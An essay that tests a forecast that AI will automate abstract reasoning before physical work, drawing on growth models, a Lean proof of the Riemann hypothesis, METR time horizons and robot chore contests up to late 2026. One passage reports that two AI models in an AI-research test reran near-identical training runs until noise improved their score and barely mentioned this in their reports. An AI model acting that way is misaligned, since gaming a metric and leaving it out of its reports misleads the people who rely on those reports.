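Many forecasts with earlier dates rely on a software-only singularity, in which AI speeds up its own progress by automating research on its software, without needing many more chips. Erdil gave about a 10% chance that, within the decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. He and Barnett argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation* that AI will create more value by doing ordinary jobs than by doing research.

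Part of their case is economic. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private research and another 0.2 to public research, together only a fifth of the growth. About half came from investment in buildings and equipment, and much of the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research.

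They also argued that research is harder to automate than it looks. They took 14 tasks of medical scientists from O*NET, a US database of occupations, and judged that only six, including writing articles and applying for grants, could be done with abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important tasks, only setting standard doses and procedures for making drugs qualified. The other four included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI that could do all 14 tasks could probably do most other jobs too.

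Medical science suits their argument because it takes place largely in laboratories. AI research is done mostly on computers, and there are good reasons to expect AI to automate it before other remote jobs. Researchers can try many ideas and keep the best one, so an AI system can be useful even if it often fails. AI companies understand the work, have records of how their staff do it and face little regulation. Their researchers are also very highly paid. If agents are as expensive to run as Erdil expects, companies will first use them to replace the most expensive people, so his argument about cost supports the early automation of AI research.

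The productivity figures don't settle the matter either, because they measure what research contributed when people did it, and AI could increase the amount of research far beyond past levels. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* adds that as people become richer, they spend more on products such as semiconductors and medical devices, whose production may be limited more by research and design than by physical work.

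Erdil and Barnett's best answer is that research also needs experiments. In AI, both the computation used for experiments and the efficiency of software were growing three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that the added computation drives the gains in efficiency. If thinking can't easily replace experiments, a million AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of how easily it can. Economists have measured how well labour and capital replace each other in US manufacturing, and by those estimates substitution was too weak to sustain such a feedback loop for long.

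### Growth if AI automates remote work first

In early 2025, Barnett estimated for Epoch AI what would happen if AI automated all remote work and no physical work. This order is simpler than Erdil's, since it groups classroom teaching with plumbing as physical work and a long software project with arithmetic as remote work. Barnett had the language model GPT-4o classify the tasks in O*NET, and it judged that 34% of them could be done remotely. Only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks in that group, so few whole jobs would disappear.

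The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one kind of work can replace another in production. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer kind limits output. Farming became vastly more productive, but people didn't want that much more food, so farming shrank to 1% or 2% of the US economy. When Britain mechanised its textile industry, by contrast, the industry became a larger part of the economy.

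Barnett used a standard formula for output:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, R is remote labour, N is physical labour and A is the level of technology. The share α is 0.34, and the elasticity σ equals 1/(1 − ρ). If all quantities start at 1 and σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1. Multiplying remote labour by 1,000 gives Y = 1/(0.34/1,000 + 0.66), or about 1.5. Adding more remote labour would raise output by almost nothing, because the physical labour term stays at 0.66. If half the displaced workers move to physical tasks, N rises by 26% and output reaches about 1.9 times its original level.

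The table gives the results of the formula for other elasticities, without any movement of workers.

| Elasticity | Where the value comes from | Output after remote labour rises 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Food and other goods, Barnett's pessimistic case | 1.5 times |
| 1 | Dividing line between the two patterns | 10 times |
| 4 | Skilled and unskilled workers, corrected for publication bias | 240 times |
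| 10 | Barnett's optimistic case | 300 times |

Whether the elasticity is above or below 1 therefore matters much more than whether it is 4 or 10. Barnett summarised his results more cautiously, saying that the economy would double in the pessimistic case and grow more than tenfold in the optimistic one, which he thought more likely. Spread over a decade, growth to 1.5 times the original size is about 4% a year, a doubling is about 7%, and a tenfold increase is about 26%.

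Barnett's main evidence for a high elasticity was the COVID-19 pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to working from home, yet output fell by only about 9% between late 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. He acknowledged that many of these people might have been doing work already suited to the home. This seriously weakens the estimate, because the tasks that moved online were probably the easiest to move. They provide little evidence about whether remote work can replace nursing or bricklaying. Government spending also supported the economy, and official statistics may have missed a decline in quality when, for example, doctors saw patients by video.

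A critic of the model found a deeper problem, which is that the elasticity need not stay constant. The critic imagined an economy of accounting firms and bricklaying firms, both of which need some remote and some physical work. Customers can easily switch from bricklaying to accounting, but neither kind of firm can replace its physical work with remote work. At first the elasticity for the whole economy is slightly above 10, as in Barnett's optimistic case. As remote labour becomes abundant, production shifts towards accounting until accounting firms also run short of physical work. Output then stalls at about 2.3 times its original level, compared with 300 times in Barnett's version.

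The critic chose these numbers as an illustration, and like Barnett's, they are not a forecast. In another version, where accounting needs hardly any physical work, output still rises about 50-fold. But the example shows that one can't infer the effect of a thousandfold change from data on a small one. Barnett's pessimistic case may not be a lower limit, since some studies of how industries use one another's products find elasticities close to zero. At an elasticity of 0.25, his formula gives a gain of only 15% if no displaced workers move.

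The economist Chad Jones has made a more general argument that the tasks AI can't do will restrain growth. In his fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The blog's author expects at least 30% by then, mainly from expecting automation to come sooner than Jones allows. Epoch AI's larger growth model, *GATE* (2025), includes bottlenecks of this kind but doesn't represent how manual and cognitive tasks differ in difficulty, so it can't show how Moravec's order would affect growth.

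Barnett's thousandfold increase also assumes that each AI worker needs little computing power. He calculated that ten billion of them would need about 250 million H100 chips if each used 1e14 FLOP/s. Erdil's figure for a brain is 1e15 FLOP/s, and he expects AI at first to be no more efficient than people at the hardest remote tasks. On those assumptions, the same workforce would need about 2.5 billion chips.

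## The predicted order against events up to December 2026

### Mathematics

AI has gone furthest in mathematics, which Erdil listed among the work AI would automate early. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns a function that governs the spacing of the prime numbers, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

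The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers verified it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the intended statement, and several proof checkers found no invalid step.

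Alpöge contributed a great deal himself. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the work took months of expert guidance and that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof alone. By contrast, most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. These results fit Erdil's forecast.

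The only obstacle he named was a shortage of high-quality data. Developers overcame much of it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this method has driven the gains in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers. The method is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. This difference has no obvious connection to evolution, and it matters for much of the later evidence.

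### Software and research

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress mainly on software tasks. It records how long skilled people take on each task, and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

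The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than its length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere between 12 and 62. Even 12 hours is more than a working day, so Erdil was right to expect fast progress in software.

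Research is a more mixed case. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model on lessons from its own mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never seen the method, each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Each had to come up with an idea, program it, run experiments and improve the result.

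Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of that method's gain, but its approach also made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduces the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their reports made little or no mention of this. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the published method, scored highest by partly rebuilding it, but still fell short. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

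This fits Erdil's account poorly, since AI research is as new as mathematics in evolutionary terms. It also shows that models need more than a score to aim at. These models had one, but each experiment was slow and expensive and gave a noisy result, whereas a proof checker gives a definite answer at once. However, Erdil limited his prediction to the abstract reasoning in research, and by April 2025 he thought the whole job would be about as hard to automate as other remote work.

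Some of METR's new tasks had no automatic check. In one, models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers to grade, and the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Grading philosophy is among the newest human skills, so evolutionary age can't explain why the models did worse at it.

AI can still speed up research that it can't do alone. METR examined this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own work probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic removed most of the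 evidence that METR found most informative. A doubling is also far below the tenfold acceleration that Erdil gave a 10% chance.

### The tests of agency

In spring 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu between them named three results that would change their minds about agency: rapid improvement on a trustworthy test, competent play of *Pokémon* games without a guide, and completion of a game released after the model's training. METR's time horizons show much of the rapid improvement that Erdil asked for. Completing a 27-hour software task requires making a plan, noticing mistakes and changing course. But METR's tasks have clear goals and checkable answers, while Erdil's complaint was about how models handle vague instructions and unexpected events. An unfamiliar game would test that more strictly. Success at an old *Pokémon* game would be weaker evidence, because there are many guides to it online.

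Tests based on ordinary paid work have given lower results than METR's. When researchers launched the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects, in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. The models tested then are now more than a year old. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six newer models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although the two in the title lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

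A model can miss that standard and still save an employee a lot of time. But the result supports Erdil's suspicion that skill at well-defined problems is a poor guide to whether AI can take over a job. It doesn't show that evolution is the reason. Much of the work at a research institute resembles METR's judgement tasks because nobody can write a program to mark it.

### The Robot Olympics

Erdil expected physical skills to be automated last, and household chores are a good test of them. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 chores in General Robots' *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, with a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each of five events (doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet cleaning). To win, it was enough to have one uncut video of a general-purpose robot doing a task without human control, in at most ten times as long as Holson had taken.

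Holson chose the tasks to expose the limits of the usual training method, in which a person steers a robot through a short activity hundreds of times and a neural network learns to copy the movements. The person usually can't feel what the robot touches and has little control over its fingers. The movements are accurate to perhaps one to three centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels. Holson thought hanging up a dress shirt, which involves buttons and a narrow sleeve, was three to ten years away.

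Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, attempted the tasks that December. It started from π0.6, a model already trained on a large and varied collection of robot data, and trained it further on each task. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data, and turning a sock inside out took about eight. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports these results:

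| Event | Highest task completed | Gold task still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Gold: go through a self-closing door that opens towards the robot | None |
| Laundry | Silver: turn a sock inside out | Hang a dress shirt, because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve |
| Tools | Gold: unlock a lock with a key | None, though the robot took the key from a table rather than from a person |
| Fingertips | Silver: pick up mock dog mess with a bag | Peel an orange, which the robot managed only with a forbidden tool |
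| Wet cleaning | Gold: wash a greasy pan | None |

Scientific American reports 11 completed tasks. The company's account describes ten, so the higher figure seems to include the orange. In a follow-up, General Robots' *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson wrote that competitors had finished nearly all the tasks in three months, about 15 months sooner than he expected. The shirt, the orange, one of the doors and a one-handed version of the key task had not been completed. He set 15 harder tasks, including separating an egg, hammering in a nail and putting a cover on a duvet. Another was to wipe up ketchup without leaving a trace, because readers had complained that the robots waved sponges about without really cleaning.

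Moravec had compared machines with a one-year-old. Holson thought robots now had "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer".

Robots that can produce a successful video are still far from doing useful work. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, and at that rate a robot would complete three such tasks in a row about one time in seven. Each task also needed its own training, and the contest didn't require a robot to work in an unfamiliar home. Physical Intelligence says it did not do everything it could to raise the success rate.

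The robots' 52% success rate can be roughly compared with METR's time horizons for software, which also assume success about half the time. The household tasks take a person a few minutes at most. The software horizon was already an hour in March 2025, nine months before the robots' attempt, and was many times longer by late 2026. AI was therefore further ahead in software than in household work, as Erdil predicted.

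Experts disagree about how long the gap will last. In September 2025, three months before Physical Intelligence's results, the roboticist Minas Liarokapis told reporters that robots able to do dexterous work in homes were more than ten years away, according to Newsday. At the World Humanoid Robot Games of 2026 in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. Fung argues in *Humanoid robots may be able to sprint and box* that doing the laundry would be a better sign that robots are ready for everyday life.

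A sprint on a flat track depends largely on motor power, and cars have been faster than people for more than a century. Clothes are difficult because they change shape whenever the robot touches them. But a theory based on evolutionary age alone would predict that robots master running after handling cloth, because running is far older.

### Driving and sight

Driverless cars are the clearest case of a machine doing physical work reliably for money. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. Narayanan wrote in January 2026 that self-driving cars were already much safer than human drivers (AI as Normal Technology). Driving demands constant attention to moving objects, and sight is one of the oldest skills. Yet cars were doing a driver's whole task while AI could not replace a software engineer.

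This counts against the simple forecast that AI will automate remote work before physical work. It counts less against Erdil's own version, in which dexterity matters as well as perception. A car only has to steer, accelerate and brake, whereas a plumber has to reach behind a sink and loosen a corroded nut by feel. The 15 years of testing also suggest that driving was hard to automate, even with the enormous amounts of data a fleet of cars can collect.

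The breakthrough in object recognition, which came years before fluent chatbots, is a stronger counterexample. Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the science by the 1980s, before Moravec published his book. They lacked graphics chips and the idea of using them for AI. If so, a shortage of computing power held computer vision back, and the quality of the brain's algorithms mattered little.

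Erdil can reply that recognising a cat in a photograph is only part of seeing. The internet also supplied huge numbers of captioned and labelled pictures, and abundant data is the other factor in his theory. He expects evolution to matter only against a background of growing computation, so a sudden increase in computing power doesn't contradict him. These are reasonable answers, but none of them uses the evolutionary history of vision to explain the early success of computer vision.

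### Whether the paradox depends on selected examples

Narayanan's broader complaint is that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and plot how hard each is for people against how hard it is for AI. Researchers instead concentrate on tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as football, or the reverse, such as web search, so the two kinds of difficulty look like opposites.

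The forum post *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* makes a similar argument from psychology. People remember the surprising cases and forget the rest. Drawing simple shapes is easy for both people and computers, and forecasting world politics is hard for both, but neither fact is memorable. The post concludes that how hard a task is for people has little or no correlation with how hard it is for computers.

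Erdil had rejected this view in his original essay. He thinks that brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles, so they should find the same things difficult, but that natural selection hides this correlation because it worked slowly and improved some skills much more than others. METR's results support him to some extent within software, where a time horizon is useful only because tasks that take people longer also tend to be harder for models. One commenter on the forum post suggested that both sides could be right, because difficulty for people and models may match closely within one kind of task even if it doesn't match between kinds.

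Narayanan's objection about selection might also apply to mathematics, since AI companies could be solving whichever famous problems happen to suit their models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, argues that the Riemann hypothesis rules this out, because people had for decades named it as the problem whose solution would be a warning sign (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). This answers the worry about selection within mathematics, but mathematics may still not be typical of abstract reasoning.

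### Whether reasoning is a separate skill

Narayanan doubts that reasoning is a single skill. He accepts that it evolved recently, but argues that it builds on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years and may be impossible to learn without that foundation. Early reasoning programs worked in closed domains with complete rules, such as chess, but failed in the real world because they lacked common sense. He wrote that AI was still far from replacing human experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research, and that much of his work is based on the idea that "superhuman AI reasoning is a myth".

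Ten months later, that is hard to maintain for mathematics. The Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to a mathematician Torres cites, so the domain is hardly narrow. Claude also didn't need a body or the ability to see and move like an animal. But it learned from text by people who had both, and may have picked up some of the older foundation that way.

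Narayanan's doubts about open-ended work, and his explanation for them, fit the evidence of 2026 better than his conclusion about superhuman reasoning does. He suggested that AI's reasoning may be limited by a lack of verifiers, meaning quick and accurate ways to tell a good answer from a bad one. Nobody can mark millions of legal arguments the way a computer marks moves in chess. AI has made its most striking progress in mathematics, which has excellent verifiers. It did badly at designing evaluations, grading philosophy and inventing a training method, where feedback is subjective, slow or noisy.

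### Whether the theory could fail

Erdil can offer a similar explanation using his theory's data factor. He can say that AI masters an old skill early because there is plenty of data, or struggles with a new one because there is too little. The table compares the two factors in five cases.

| Skill | Evolutionary age | Data or feedback | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | New | Automatic checking | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with expert guidance |
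| Programming | New | Abundant code, automatic tests | Half of tasks that take people up to 27 hours |
| Designing and grading research | New | Little reliable feedback | Below human standard |
| Recognising objects in pictures | Old | Abundant labelled images | Matched people in the 2010s |
| Household chores | Old | Few recordings of movement | 52% success on selected tasks |

Data and feedback alone sort all five examples correctly, while age gets the third and fourth wrong. Five chosen examples can't settle which factor matters more, for the reason Narayanan gives, but they suggest that the data factor explains most of the order and that evolution adds less than Erdil's essay implies.

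The two factors are also hard to separate because people tend to leave few records of evolutionarily old skills. Physical Intelligence notes that nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to clean a pan, since everyone knows how but can't put it into words. The company therefore treats the paradox as a problem of scarce data. When it gave the same further training to an ordinary vision and language model without the earlier robot training, the model completed none of the tasks. With that robot training, a few hours of data per task were often enough. One might have expected the tasks to need far more data if evolution had made these skills exceptionally hard to learn.

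The theory implies that, with equally good data, AI should find an old skill harder to match than a new one, and that no old skill with scarce data should be automated before a new skill with abundant data. Reliable robot plumbers would refute it if they arrived while AI still struggled with routine programming, but nothing like that has happened. A more precise test would measure how many examples AI needs to match people at skills of different ages. Physical Intelligence's nine hours don't measure this, because they exclude the robot data used beforehand and yielded success only about half the time.
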